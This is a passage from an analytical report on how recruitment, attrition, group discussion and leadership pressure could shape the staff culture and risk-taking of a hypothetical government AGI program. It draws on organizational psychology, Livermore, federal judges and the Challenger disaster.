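Recruitment advertising is the cheapest thing to change. In *More Than Public Service*, Elizabeth Linos (2018) tested recruitment messages with the police department in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which wanted more applicants and a more diverse pool, by sending residents postcards with different reasons to join. Messages about serving the public did not attract additional applicants. Messages about the challenge of the job or its career benefits made people about three times as likely to apply as the control group, with no visible loss in applicants' quality. These messages worked particularly well for women and people of color.

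One explanation is that people drawn to police work by public service learned nothing new from the postcard, because they already knew the job offered a chance to serve. Security hawks would hardly need an advertisement to learn that a state AGI program might help beat China. Messages about hard technical problems or the chance to test dangerous models could reach people who had not thought of applying. The comparison is loose, because joining a police force is very different from leaving an AI company. Linos also studied who applied, not how they later behaved. In the Ugandan experiment, by contrast, an appeal to personal gain discouraged some of the most committed candidates.

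Advertising with varied messages would cost little, but the government would have to vet the additional applicants, and a larger pool could include more foreign agents. The messages would also have to be true. If the government advertised safety work and then assigned people to speed up training, those who had joined for the safety work would be the most likely to leave.

Researchers would lose less pay and freedom if they joined on short secondments, working for the program for perhaps a year and then returning to their employers. Such secondments might attract career-minded people who would never take a permanent post. Secondees could also disagree with their managers more safely, because they would have other jobs to return to. Tech Force's two-year terms are a step in this direction.

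Secondments are hard to combine with secrecy. Getting a top secret clearance would take 243 days, two-thirds as long as a one-year stay. More people would also learn the program's secrets. If a team of 300 were completely replaced every year, 900 people would work there over three years. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something serious, the chance of at least one leak would be 59 percent, compared with 26 percent for a fixed team. Secondees would also return to companies that compete with one another, and would have trouble forgetting what they had learned. The program could limit the damage by keeping them away from model weights, but then it would get less of their help with the most dangerous systems.

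Publication rights would appeal to the researchers most put off by secrecy. A program could promise to publish safety findings unless a reviewer gave written reasons for withholding them within 60 days. This would mean more to candidates than a general promise of openness, because officials couldn't block a paper by failing to reply. The reviewers would need to understand the research, and they would sometimes make mistakes. A paper on how to detect deception in a model might also help a rival build a better model. Strict reviewers would protect secrets but make the promise worthless, and candidates would probably learn this from people already inside.

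The program could also let researchers bring their own ideas. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to AI safety that the project pursues. Her reason is that it isn't yet clear which will work, but separate teams could also help with recruitment, since many scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to choose their research. Some staff and computing power would go to approaches that failed. If every team needed access to the most advanced model, more people could steal it.

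Exceptions to the citizenship rule would widen the pool most, but they would also risk admitting spies. The Manhattan Project accepted a group of scientists from Britain. The group included Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who was still a Polish citizen and later left the project, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A rule that admitted only Americans would have kept out both men, but not Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets.

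## How the first recruits' values become the program's culture

The people a program hires first usually help hire the rest. They interview candidates and decide whose work looks promising, and researchers elsewhere judge the program partly by who already works there. A slightly unusual first group of recruits could therefore grow into a very unusual organization without anyone planning it. Psychologists have tested this idea on companies and conscripts, but not on a secret AI laboratory, so it applies to a state AGI program only by analogy.

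### From founders to a like-minded staff

In 1987 the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition theory, whose slogan is "the people make the place." Founders set an organization's goals, and people who like those goals apply (attraction). Managers then choose among the applicants and tend to favor those who resemble themselves (selection). Newcomers take up to a year to work out how well they fit, according to the Fox School of Business (2018), and those who fit badly are more likely to leave (attrition). Those who stay attract and choose the next recruits.

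This cycle can work without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a state program's first director sees China as the main danger and hires deputies who agree. A safety idealist hears a lot about Chinese progress in her interview and almost nothing about testing, so she takes another job. Another safety idealist joins, finds that his colleagues think his concerns are a distraction, and leaves after a year. The director may believe that she hired the best people available.

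Schneider thought this was bad for organizations, because similar people might be less innovative. In a government program it could also hinder a change of policy. A president could replace the director in a day, but the new director would inherit managers and interviewers the old one had picked.

Evidence on how much leaders shape a staff is mostly indirect. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* describes a 2005 study by Giberson, Resick and Dickson in which employees' personalities tended to match their chief executive's. That fits the theory that leaders shape their staff, but boards may also choose chief executives who suit the staff.

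### How alike colleagues really are

The theory predicts that people in the same organization will be more alike than people in different ones. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) tested this on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations, using the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which rates people on scales such as introversion to extraversion. A manager's organization accounted for 24 percent of the variation in scores, or 16 percent after allowing for differences between industries.

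That is a real effect, but it leaves a lot of variety within each organization. If 24 percent of the variation is between organizations, the other 76 percent is within them. The standard deviation of scores inside a typical organization would then be about 87 percent (√0.76) of the standard deviation among all managers, so colleagues would differ from one another almost as much as managers in general do.

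*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, the European study that describes Giberson's work, measured similarity inside organizations more directly. It covered 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries. It found that personalities differed between organizations, but that agreement within them was only 10 to 39 percent, compared with 56 to 68 percent within countries. Few people choose their country as they choose an employer, so a group can be alike for reasons other than sorting. But the average organization contributed only about 17 managers, which makes similarity within organizations harder to detect.

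Neither study followed an organization over time, so neither could show its staff growing more alike. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) tracked employees at three South Korean companies and found that they did grow more alike, particularly in extraversion. The employers' choice among applicants contributed more to this than who applied or who left. If that held in a state AGI program, the people on its hiring panels would do more to make its staff alike than the people who quit.

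Other tests have found small effects or none. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used the German panel survey to study occupations from 2005 to 2017. It found that people with similar personalities joined similar occupations, that misfits were more likely to leave, and that those who stayed became more alike, but the differences were tiny. In the first four years, the average personality gap was 22.85 on the study's scale between two people who stayed in an occupation and 22.90 between someone who stayed and someone who left. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people who chose between job offers from two organizations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no support for the hypothesis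 among people deciding whether to stay.

Nearly all of these tests measured personality, but a state AGI program's culture would depend more on beliefs about China, the government and the dangers of AI. Sorting by belief could be much stronger than sorting by personality, since introverts and extraverts can both be content training models. Schneider's theory covers values and attitudes as well as personality, so small effects in personality studies don't show that the program's staff would hold varied views about AI.

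### What departures alone can do

Uneven departures could reduce the share of people with doubts about safety, just as they raised the hawks' share in an earlier example. Suppose a program starts with 30 people who doubt that its work is safe enough and 70 who don't. Each year 25 percent of the skeptics and 8 percent of the others leave. Nobody joins or changes their mind.

| | Skeptics | Others | Skeptics' share |
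|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After 1 year | 23 | 64 | 26% |
| After 2 years | 17 | 59 | 22% |
| After 3 years | 13 | 55 | 19% |
| After 4 years | 9 | 50 | 16% |

Each year the ratio of skeptics to others falls to 0.75/0.92, or about 82 percent, of its previous value. If 25 percent of each group left every year, more than two-thirds of the staff would be gone after four years, but skeptics would still be 30 percent of those who remained.

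A real program would replace the people who left. If 30 percent of the replacements were skeptics, as in the first intake, skeptics would make up 19 percent of the staff after four years and eventually about 12 percent. To keep them at 30 percent of the staff, 57 percent of the replacements would have to be skeptics. The program would probably have trouble getting even 30 percent, because the people who left would tell their friends why. If only 15 percent of the replacements were skeptics, their share of the staff would eventually fall to about 5 percent.

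The leaving rates in this example are invented, and a three-to-one gap may be too large. The best evidence that misfits leave comes from a study of top management teams at 93 American bank holding companies over four years. Jackson, Brett and colleagues found that executives who differed from their teammates in traits such as age, education and career experience were more likely to leave, and that more varied teams had higher turnover. They did not measure whether the executives disagreed about how to run the bank.

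The figures could be the same if skeptics changed their minds instead of leaving. If nobody left and about 15 percent of the remaining skeptics were persuaded each year, the skeptics' share would also fall from 30 to 16 percent in four years.

### Whether the people who stay become more extreme

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has suggested that moderates may be the first to leave a group after a shock, which makes the remaining members more extreme on average. His essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) compares this to a way of cooling trapped atoms, in which the fastest atoms escape and the average energy of the rest falls.

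Suppose five researchers would accept risks of catastrophe of up to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent, an average of 6 percent. If the most cautious one leaves, the average rises to 7 percent, and the researcher who would accept 4 percent now stands out as the most cautious. If she leaves too, the average rises to 8 percent, even though none of the remaining three has changed her mind.

This process could also stop. The first researcher to leave was 4 points below the group's average, the second was 3 points below, and the most cautious of the remaining three is only 2 points below. If people leave only when they feel far from their colleagues, that researcher might stay. For the group to keep getting more extreme, its remaining members would probably have to influence one another. Yudkowsky thinks they do, because without the moderates they hear arguments from only one side. Psychologists have studied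 a similar effect, called group polarization, in discussion groups.

Yudkowsky's evidence that groups become more extreme when their moderates leave is anecdotal. According to the 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, one member of a flying saucer cult walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and Yudkowsky suspects that this member had been a restraining influence. By late 2025 critics were disputing that book. He also mentions followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who split after her affair with a colleague was exposed, and a mailing list that moved left after a few members insulted its libertarians until most of them quit. Each story fits his hypothesis, but nobody measured the members' beliefs before and after. Each remaining cult member might also have become more fervent because they couldn't bear to admit a mistake, which is the usual explanation.

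Sometimes the people who leave are those with stronger views, rather than the moderates. A program that adopted strict testing could lose its most impatient hawks, and one that compromised could lose both its most cautious and its least cautious people. In the example, if the researchers with limits of 2 and 10 percent both left, the average would still be 6 percent and the group would be more moderate than before. Who leaves after a shock depends on whom it offends. The discovery that leaders had hidden a dangerous test result would probably drive out cautious people, whereas a treaty with China might drive out hawks.

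Yudkowsky advises waiting well past the point where throwing out a dissenter seems justified, because he thinks one tolerated contrarian makes it easier for others to voice milder disagreements. But he also accepts the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's argument that scientists make faster progress when they share a technical language and stop explaining the basics to outsiders. An AGI program would need a good deal of such agreement to get anything done, and its leaders could easily mistake doubts about safety for a failure to understand the work.

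### What military service changed in young Germans

Germany's draft let researchers separate selection from socialization by measuring men before and after their service and comparing those who chose the army with those who didn't. Until 2011 young men had to serve, but conscientious objectors could do civilian service instead. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Joshua Jackson and colleagues followed male high school students through this choice and for several years afterward.

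Even at school, those who later chose the army were less agreeable (less warm and considerate toward others), less anxious and less open to new experiences than those who did not. The gap in agreeableness was the largest, at 0.29 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen soldier would be less agreeable than a randomly chosen civilian about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

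The researchers looked for socialization by matching 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had had similar personalities beforehand. Fradera (2012) explains in *Be all you can be* that both groups grew more agreeable over the next two years, as young adults usually do, but the soldiers' gain was about a third smaller (0.21 standard deviations, against 0.32). The soldiers were still less agreeable than the civilians five years after training, even though many had gone on to college or ordinary jobs. The two groups otherwise changed in much the same way. For example, both became more conscientious, so military service didn't make the men more disciplined.

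The evidence is stronger for selection than for socialization. In *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, Schult and Sparfeldt (2015) used a more representative sample that included men from all types of school. They found nearly the same initial gap in agreeableness, 0.33 standard deviations, but no sign that the army widened it. If anything, the gap narrowed, from 0.30 to 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. But with only 55 soldiers and 74 civilians, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Jackson's team reported.

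The draftees served for nine months and knew when they would leave. Researchers in a state AGI program would have chosen the work as a career and might stay for years, so the program would have more time to change them. They would also be older, and agreeableness is different from a view about how much danger is acceptable. The German research shows that selection and socialization can work in the same direction, and that the resulting differences can be modest even in an army, which sets out to change its recruits.

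### How Livermore's scientists came to agree

A nuclear weapons laboratory resembles a government AGI program much more closely than an army does. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began studying weapons scientists in the 1980s, mainly at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, founded in 1952. Without a clearance he couldn't follow them to work, so he shared houses with laboratory employees, went to their churches and joined their sports teams. He also interviewed dozens of scientists, starting with one who gave him the names of five colleagues.

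Gusterson met more liberals than conservatives among the weapons scientists at Livermore, according to his *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, though he had expected to find conservatives who feared communism. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights, and most were active Christians, generally in moderate churches. When he asked why they had joined, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork, the supercomputers and the lasers, and hardly mentioned politics. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus 2002) describes one former Vietnam War protester who took the job when the market for scientists was poor. In the terms used earlier, Livermore had hired few hawks and many people who wanted interesting work or had weak outside options.

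They nevertheless agreed that nuclear weapons kept the peace and would never be used, and most trusted Western countries with them but not countries like Iran. One scientist told Gusterson that he could never work on conventional weapons. He thought it would be immoral because weapons like napalm were meant to kill people, while nuclear bombs were meant to prevent war.

Much of this agreement seems to have come from the work, which Gusterson described in an interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott. New designers served an apprenticeship until they got a nuclear test of their own. They competed to have their ideas accepted, and in the last weeks before a test they might work 80 hours a week and sleep in their offices. Chemists, engineers and machinists became close friends. They called what they were building a "device," never a bomb, and said that people in a nuclear attack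 were "carbonized" rather than burned. *Nuclear Rites*, Gusterson's 1996 book about Livermore, treats the tests as rites of passage that gave scientists confidence in their control over the weapons, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997).

After a successful bomb test, someone who had spent months mastering the device, among friends who trusted it, might feel surer that deterrence would work for another 50 years, even though the test showed only that the bomb worked. Members of an AGI team might similarly grow more confident about the next model each time they trained a more capable one and nothing terrible happened, even if the next one posed a new kind of danger. Unlike bomb designers, however, they couldn't take comfort in the belief that nobody would ever use what they built, since the program would be building it to be used.

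Livermore is the strongest evidence against explaining a program's culture by selection alone, because people with varied politics came to share a view of their work there. But their opinions about nuclear weapons may have varied less than their politics. Liberals who thought the weapons were wicked presumably never applied. Gusterson met only people who had applied and stayed, and nobody had recorded what they thought of deterrence on their first day. The work may also have attracted people of a certain temperament. A professor told Gusterson that the kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the cutthroat ones became professors. In Germany, by contrast, the less agreeable men chose the army.

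The most plausible reading is that selection removed people with strong objections and the work then persuaded those who had no firm view. A state AGI program might have many recruits without firm views. A patriot undecided about racing China, or an engineer who came for the computing power, could be much easier to persuade than a committed safety idealist. In the invented pool of a thousand researchers, patriots and people with weak outside options together outnumbered hawks among those who took the original offer. If the work made most of these two groups hawkish, a program that began with a minority of hawks could end up with a large majority of them.

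### What secrecy and isolation could add

Livermore's scientists thought about ethics, but mostly alone. They repeatedly told Gusterson that he was lucky to be talking to them, because their colleagues didn't think about such things. They had no place at the laboratory to discuss the subject together, so each could believe that he was the only one with doubts. If 30 people in an AGI program of 100 privately worried about a model and none mentioned it, the program would act as if nobody was worried.

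Secrecy would make this worse. A researcher at a company can describe a problem at work, at least vaguely, to a spouse or an old classmate. Weapons scientists couldn't, and their families told Gusterson that in the months before a test they felt they had lost someone. Vetting can also strengthen the bond among those who pass. Gusterson describes the security clearance as another rite of passage, according to Danny Reviews' *Nuclear Rites* (1998). People who can discuss their work with only a few colleagues have to rely on those colleagues for most of the reactions they get to it.

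Classification rules don't explain everything Gusterson saw at the laboratories. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, most people he met there didn't know that Article 6 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a public document, commits the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms race. One well-educated warhead designer flatly denied it, so Gusterson mailed him a copy. The designer had little reason to read the treaty before then, because the question had never come up in his job or among his colleagues.

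Isolation might also keep some skeptics in the program. A researcher who can't show anyone her recent work, or who lives at a remote site where her partner has found a job, may tolerate a lot before she quits. Skeptics would then leave more slowly, which would slow the change in the attrition example. But they would spend more years among people who disagreed with them, and some would change their minds or stop arguing. A program could therefore have low turnover and a staff that looks fairly varied, but hardly any open disagreement.

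No study compares a secret laboratory with an otherwise similar open one, so we don't know how large these effects are. Livermore's staff lived in an ordinary town about an hour from San Francisco, and protesters regularly reminded them what other people thought of their work. If they could still form a common outlook, a program isolated on a guarded desert site would probably have no trouble doing so.

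### What keeps a staff varied

Rotation reduces the effect of uneven attrition because it removes people regardless of their views. In the earlier example, skeptics were 30 percent of new recruits but eventually settled at 12 percent of the staff. If the program also rotated out a fifth of everyone who would otherwise have stayed each year, and hired replacements in the same way, skeptics would settle at 22 percent. But the staff would be much less experienced, because about 29 percent would be new each year, compared with 10 percent without rotation. All the new staff would also need clearances.

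Making the job more bearable for skeptics would do nearly as much. If 15 percent of them left each year instead of 25 percent, their share would settle at about 19 percent without any rotation. To achieve that, the program would have to find out why they leave and act on some of their warnings.

Hiring from outside also helps. In the study of bank executives, companies that filled senior posts internally went on to have more uniform teams. Managers of a state program would be tempted to promote from within, because existing staff would already have clearances and know the program's secrets. After ten years, all of the program's leaders might have learned the job from one another.

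Hiring people from different professions could bring in more variety than hiring the same kind of engineer from different companies. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) found, in a sample of 6,582 people, that personalities were alike within occupations as well as within organizations, and several other studies have found that occupation matters more than organization. A biosecurity specialist or a former accident investigator might notice dangers that machine learning researchers would miss. But they would need enough standing to be heard, and leaders who had all trained models might treat them as outsiders.

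Ties outside the program can remind researchers that other people see their work differently, but may not change what they do. In the 1980s, some Livermore scientists' local churches turned against the laboratory. MIT News reports that Christian scientists at the laboratory suffered badly from this but continued their work. A scientist who thinks she is preventing a world war can endure her church's disapproval, especially if she thinks the minister doesn't understand deterrence.

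Criticism from other AI researchers would be harder to dismiss. A program could let its staff attend conferences, publish on unclassified problems and keep working with former colleagues on safety tests that don't reveal its secrets. Staff would then regularly meet people who understood the technology and had decided not to join. Security officers would have good reasons to dislike all of these contacts, and researchers might come to dislike them too if they kept being asked why they had taken the job.

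## How the makeup of the staff affects risky decisions

The staff's values would change an AGI program's risks only if they influenced particular choices, such as whether to start a training run, skip a test or deploy a model. A director or a president would probably make the biggest of these, but staff would design the tests, summarize the results and sit on the review panels. The evidence on how much the makeup of a staff affects such decisions comes from discussion groups, judges, procurement officers and the space shuttle program, so it applies to a state AGI program only by analogy.

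### Before anyone votes

Suppose a program must decide whether to deploy a new model that has a dangerous ability. If each test has an independent 30 percent chance of revealing the ability, ten tests would find it 97 percent of the time and five would find it 83 percent of the time. A tester who thinks the model is probably safe may sincerely see little reason to run more than five, since she expects the rest to find nothing. If optimists are more likely to join the program, its testing could therefore be weaker even if no one is reckless.

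When testers report their findings, one who thinks a disturbing result was a fluke may put it in an appendix, while a more worried colleague would put it on the first page. The placement matters because summaries get shorter as they move up an organization. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how engineers preparing for shuttle launches had day-long arguments over thick packages of charts, but the top review covered the matter in two pages and ten minutes.

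Staff also use discretion wherever the rules are vague. If a rule requires "adequate" testing, somebody has to decide what is adequate. An engineer who sees a strange reading at midnight has to decide whether to interrupt an expensive training run or wait until morning to investigate.

Small differences at each of these points multiply. Suppose leaders hear about a real danger only if someone tests for it, takes the result seriously and reports it clearly. If each of these happens 80 percent of the time, leaders hear about the danger 51 percent of the time. At 65 percent each, that falls to 27 percent.

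### A panel of five

Voting can magnify small differences too. Suppose five reviewers vote independently on whether to go ahead with a training run, and the majority decides. If each has a 50 percent chance of voting yes, the panel approves half of all runs. If each has a 65 percent chance, the panel approves 76 percent.

| Each member's chance of favoring "go" | Majority of five approves | All five approve |
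|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 65% | 76% | 12% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |

One appointment can change how often a panel approves runs. If four members of a five-person panel each have a 50 percent chance of favoring "go" and the fifth has a 90 percent chance, a majority vote approves 65 percent of runs. Requiring unanimity would make approval much rarer, but it would also let one very cautious member block safe runs.

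Real reviewers read the same reports and listen to one another, so their votes aren't independent. If the other four always copied the first speaker, the panel would approve 65 percent of runs, just as one person would. If each member formed a view alone and the minority then always gave in, the panel would still approve 76 percent, but every approval would be unanimous, compared with only 12 percent of runs getting unanimous approval if the votes were independent. A director who saw a 5–0 vote could easily think the case for going ahead was much stronger than it was.

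### What discussion does to a like-minded group

Discussion can also change what the members believe. For his 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, James Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person who had to choose between a safe option with a moderately good outcome and a risky one that could turn out very well. After discussing the problem in a group, people gave considerably riskier advice than they had alone.

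Later experiments showed that groups don't always become bolder. In group polarization, discussion pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, so a cautious group tends to become more cautious (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995, *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*). In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after talking. The participants were 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. By 1995, more than 200 studies had found polarization in groups whose members all leaned the same way.

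One explanation for why like-minded groups become more extreme is that the new arguments their members hear mostly support what they already think. Another is that members want to seem at least as committed as their colleagues, so they shift their views when they learn what the others think. Brauer and colleagues tested a third, that people persuade themselves by repeating their own opinions. They put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political issues, then paired them off, varying how often each person stated a view and how often they heard one. Stating a view more often made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members borrowed each other's arguments. Staff who regularly explained to each other why the program had to move fast might come to believe it more firmly, even if nobody offered a new reason.

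Newer experiments have found the same pattern in groups whose members all lean the same way. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared one-sided groups with groups that included both sides. On a scale from 0 to 3, discussion made opinions 0.32 points more extreme in the one-sided groups and had no significant effect in the mixed ones.

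Other studies found less polarization or none. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which ordinary citizens discuss policy in small groups, and found no routine or strong polarization across 2,601 combinations of group and issue. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers two large online polls spanning 32 countries, in which groups converged on some issues and diverged on others. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had groups decide how to divide money, and discussion made people more moderate, even in like-minded groups. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017), groups shifted significantly toward risk on only one side of the policy question.

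Deliberative Polls bring together people with different views and give them balanced information, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A review panel in a secret program would be more like the Colorado groups, because self-selection and vetting would already have removed many of the people who disagreed. If discussion raised each member's chance of favoring "go" from 65 to 75 percent, the panel's approval rate would rise from 76 to 90 percent, even if members then voted independently.

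### Judges who sit in threes

Most of these experiments used students or volunteers with little at stake. American federal appeals courts offer a more realistic test because they assign judges to three-member panels at random. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) studied cases on contested subjects such as affirmative action, campaign finance and environmental regulation, and used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's ideology.

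Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. The table compares the panels' actual rulings with those expected if judges had voted independently at these rates.

| Judges on the panel | Liberal rulings | Expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 51% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% | 45% |
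| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% | 38% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 32% |

The gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels was 27 points, compared with an expected 19. The extra 8 points came almost entirely from the all-Democratic panels, so the calculation doesn't show that all like-minded groups polarize equally. The calculation is also rough, because judges on a panel hear the same case and would often agree anyway.

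One judge from the other party made a noticeable difference despite being outvoted. Adding a Republican appointee to a Democratic majority cut liberal rulings from 61 to 50 percent. Sunstein and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from persuasion, bargaining over the wording or a wish to avoid a dissent. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles 2009) also reports that when courts reviewed government agencies' decisions, voting was most politicized on panels whose judges all came from one party. A state program might therefore benefit considerably from having one person on a panel of hawks who is skeptical on safety grounds, provided that person felt able to argue.

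Judges' colleagues didn't always affect their votes. In abortion and death penalty cases, judges from the two parties voted differently, but they seemed to follow their own convictions whoever sat with them. In criminal appeals and two other areas, there was no difference between the parties. Researchers with very firm views about AI might resist their colleagues' influence as the judges did on abortion, while undecided recruits would be easier to sway.

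### When a biased official is useful

A government might respond by trying to hire neutral reviewers. Prendergast, whose account of self-selection came up earlier, argues that a biased official often does the job better. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), the working version of his 2007 paper, models an official who must find out what treatment a client deserves. Nobody can observe how hard she investigates. Her utility is

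w − d + vB,

where w is her wage, d is the cost to her of a careful investigation (zero if she is careless), B is how much the client benefits from the decision, and v is how much she cares about the client.

An official who sympathizes with a client works harder if the client wants an accurate decision. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about him has a reason to get the diagnosis right. A tax cheat would prefer a careless inspector, so the government does better with an inspector who is hostile to him.

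Officials who are hostile to their clients can also be useful when clients can complain about mistakes. A customer who gets too little change points it out, but one who gets too much can keep quiet, so the shop corrects only the mistakes that hurt customers. In Prendergast's model, clients gain from careless decisions because they can get harmful mistakes reversed and keep quiet about helpful ones, so an official who sympathizes with them has less reason to be accurate than a hostile one.

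A safety tester's "client" at a state AGI program would be the team that wants its model approved. That team would protest if she wrongly failed a safe model, but would probably not notice if she wrongly passed a dangerous one. The public wouldn't know the dangerous model existed, so it couldn't complain about it.

Imagine 100 safe models and 100 dangerous ones. A neutral tester wrongly fails 10 of the safe models and wrongly passes 10 of the dangerous ones. The developers get 8 of the wrongful failures reversed, so the program ends up blocking 2 safe models and releasing 10 dangerous ones. A more suspicious tester wrongly fails 20 safe models and wrongly passes 5 dangerous ones. If the developers again get four-fifths of her wrongful failures reversed, the program blocks 4 safe models and releases 5 dangerous ones. (Prendergast's officials differ in effort, whereas these testers differ in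 how readily they fail a model, but one-sided complaints matter in both cases.)

The example depends on appeals reversing only mistakes. If the developers could also persuade managers to overturn a fifth of the correct decisions to fail a model, another 19 dangerous models would get past the suspicious tester. Her bias would do little good unless managers could tell justified complaints from unjustified ones.

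Volunteers for testing jobs might also be biased against testing. In Prendergast's model, the applicants who disagree most with the employer will give up the most pay to act on their own views, so someone who thinks safety tests are a nuisance might take a testing job to approve models with little scrutiny.

### Officials who disagree with the president

The best evidence that officials' values affect measurable results comes from people who manage government contracts. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then matched more than 15,000 procurement officers to about 1.1 million contracts for services and construction. When the presidency changed parties, some officers started or stopped sharing the president's party, so the study could compare the same officer's work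 under presidents of her own party and of the other party.

The average contract cost 18.6 percent more than its initial price. When an officer's party was out of power, her contracts overran by roughly an extra 1 percent of the initial price, about 6 percent of the average overrun. For contracts of at least $25,000 the effect was 1.8 percentage points, while for smaller ones it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was also larger for goods and services whose overruns were hard to predict. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late.

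The officers' workloads and contract types didn't change noticeably when the presidency changed parties, so managers don't seem to have given the misaligned officers harder jobs. In a large survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their organization's mission when their own party held the White House. Spenkuch and colleagues interpret this as a morale effect.

Low morale apparently made these officers do the same work less well, but the study doesn't show that Republicans or Democrats took more risks. The closest parallel in a state AGI program would be a new president ordering more testing from a staff of hawks, who might follow the order but put little effort into finding problems. Civil servants in the study mostly stayed when the president changed, with some sign of extra departures among senior executives. A program could therefore have reluctant testers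 for years, at least among those without good outside offers.

The effect is modest, and the data exclude the Defense Department and some other sensitive agencies, which a state AGI program might resemble most. Managing a contract is also routine work, and its final cost can be compared with the original price. Nobody has comparable figures for decisions about rare disasters.

### Whether leaders and deadlines decide anyway

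The main objection to all this is that leaders, deadlines and rivalry may determine how much risk a program takes, whoever works there. Suppose a director orders half of all training runs to go ahead regardless and follows the panel on the rest. If a change in the panel's makeup raised its approval rate from 50 to 76 percent, the share of runs that go ahead would rise from 75 to 88 percent, half as large an increase. If the director ignored the panel altogether, its makeup would have no effect on how many runs go ahead.

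The *Challenger* disaster seems to support the objection. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew, because rubber O-ring seals had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching because they worried about the cold's effect on the seals, but NASA managers went ahead. A presidential commission blamed flawed decision making, and the press concluded that managers had knowingly risked lives to stay on schedule.

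Vaughan began with the same view and expected to write about misconduct. After going through NASA's records, she concluded that managers and engineers had made a mistake together while following the rules. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analyzed it and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and gradually more. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Even Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most strongly that night, had earlier agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

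She traces these decisions largely to pressures that no individual at NASA had created. The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget and judged it by its efficiency, so the agency launched more often and watched its costs. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea.

NASA's staff don't appear to have been unusually fond of risk. NASA delayed launches so often that the press made fun of it, and *Challenger* itself had been delayed three times. The engineers who opposed the launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after what the publisher of Vaughan (2015), *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls a similar decision-making process. Many of the staff must have changed in the seventeen years between the accidents. If careful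 engineers can drift into disaster twice, hiring safety idealists might not be enough to keep an AGI program from doing the same.

The makeup of the staff may still have mattered in the *Challenger* decision. Seven of the 15 working engineers on that night's conference call opposed the launch, so people under the same pressure disagreed about the same evidence. Boisjoly complained that the manuscript Vaughan sent to the participants made them "sound like puppets." If nearly all the engineers had objected, the call might have ended differently, though nobody can know.

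Vaughan's own explanation also depends partly on who worked at NASA. Managers and engineers had similar training, which taught them to expect tight budgets, respect the hierarchy and compromise between cost and safety. A NASA manager told her that they thought alike because they were all engineers. A state program that hired mostly from a few AI companies might likewise have managers and researchers who learned the same habits under commercial deadlines.

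### When the staff's values matter most

Pressure from above and the staff's values can both affect a decision, and their relative importance probably depends on the decision. Values matter less when the evidence clearly shows that the risk is very low or very high. Suppose a hawk would accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and a safety idealist would accept 2 percent. If tests showed a 1 percent chance, both would go ahead, and at 40 percent both would stop. They would disagree at 8 percent, or if the evidence were so ambiguous that each could believe a different number.

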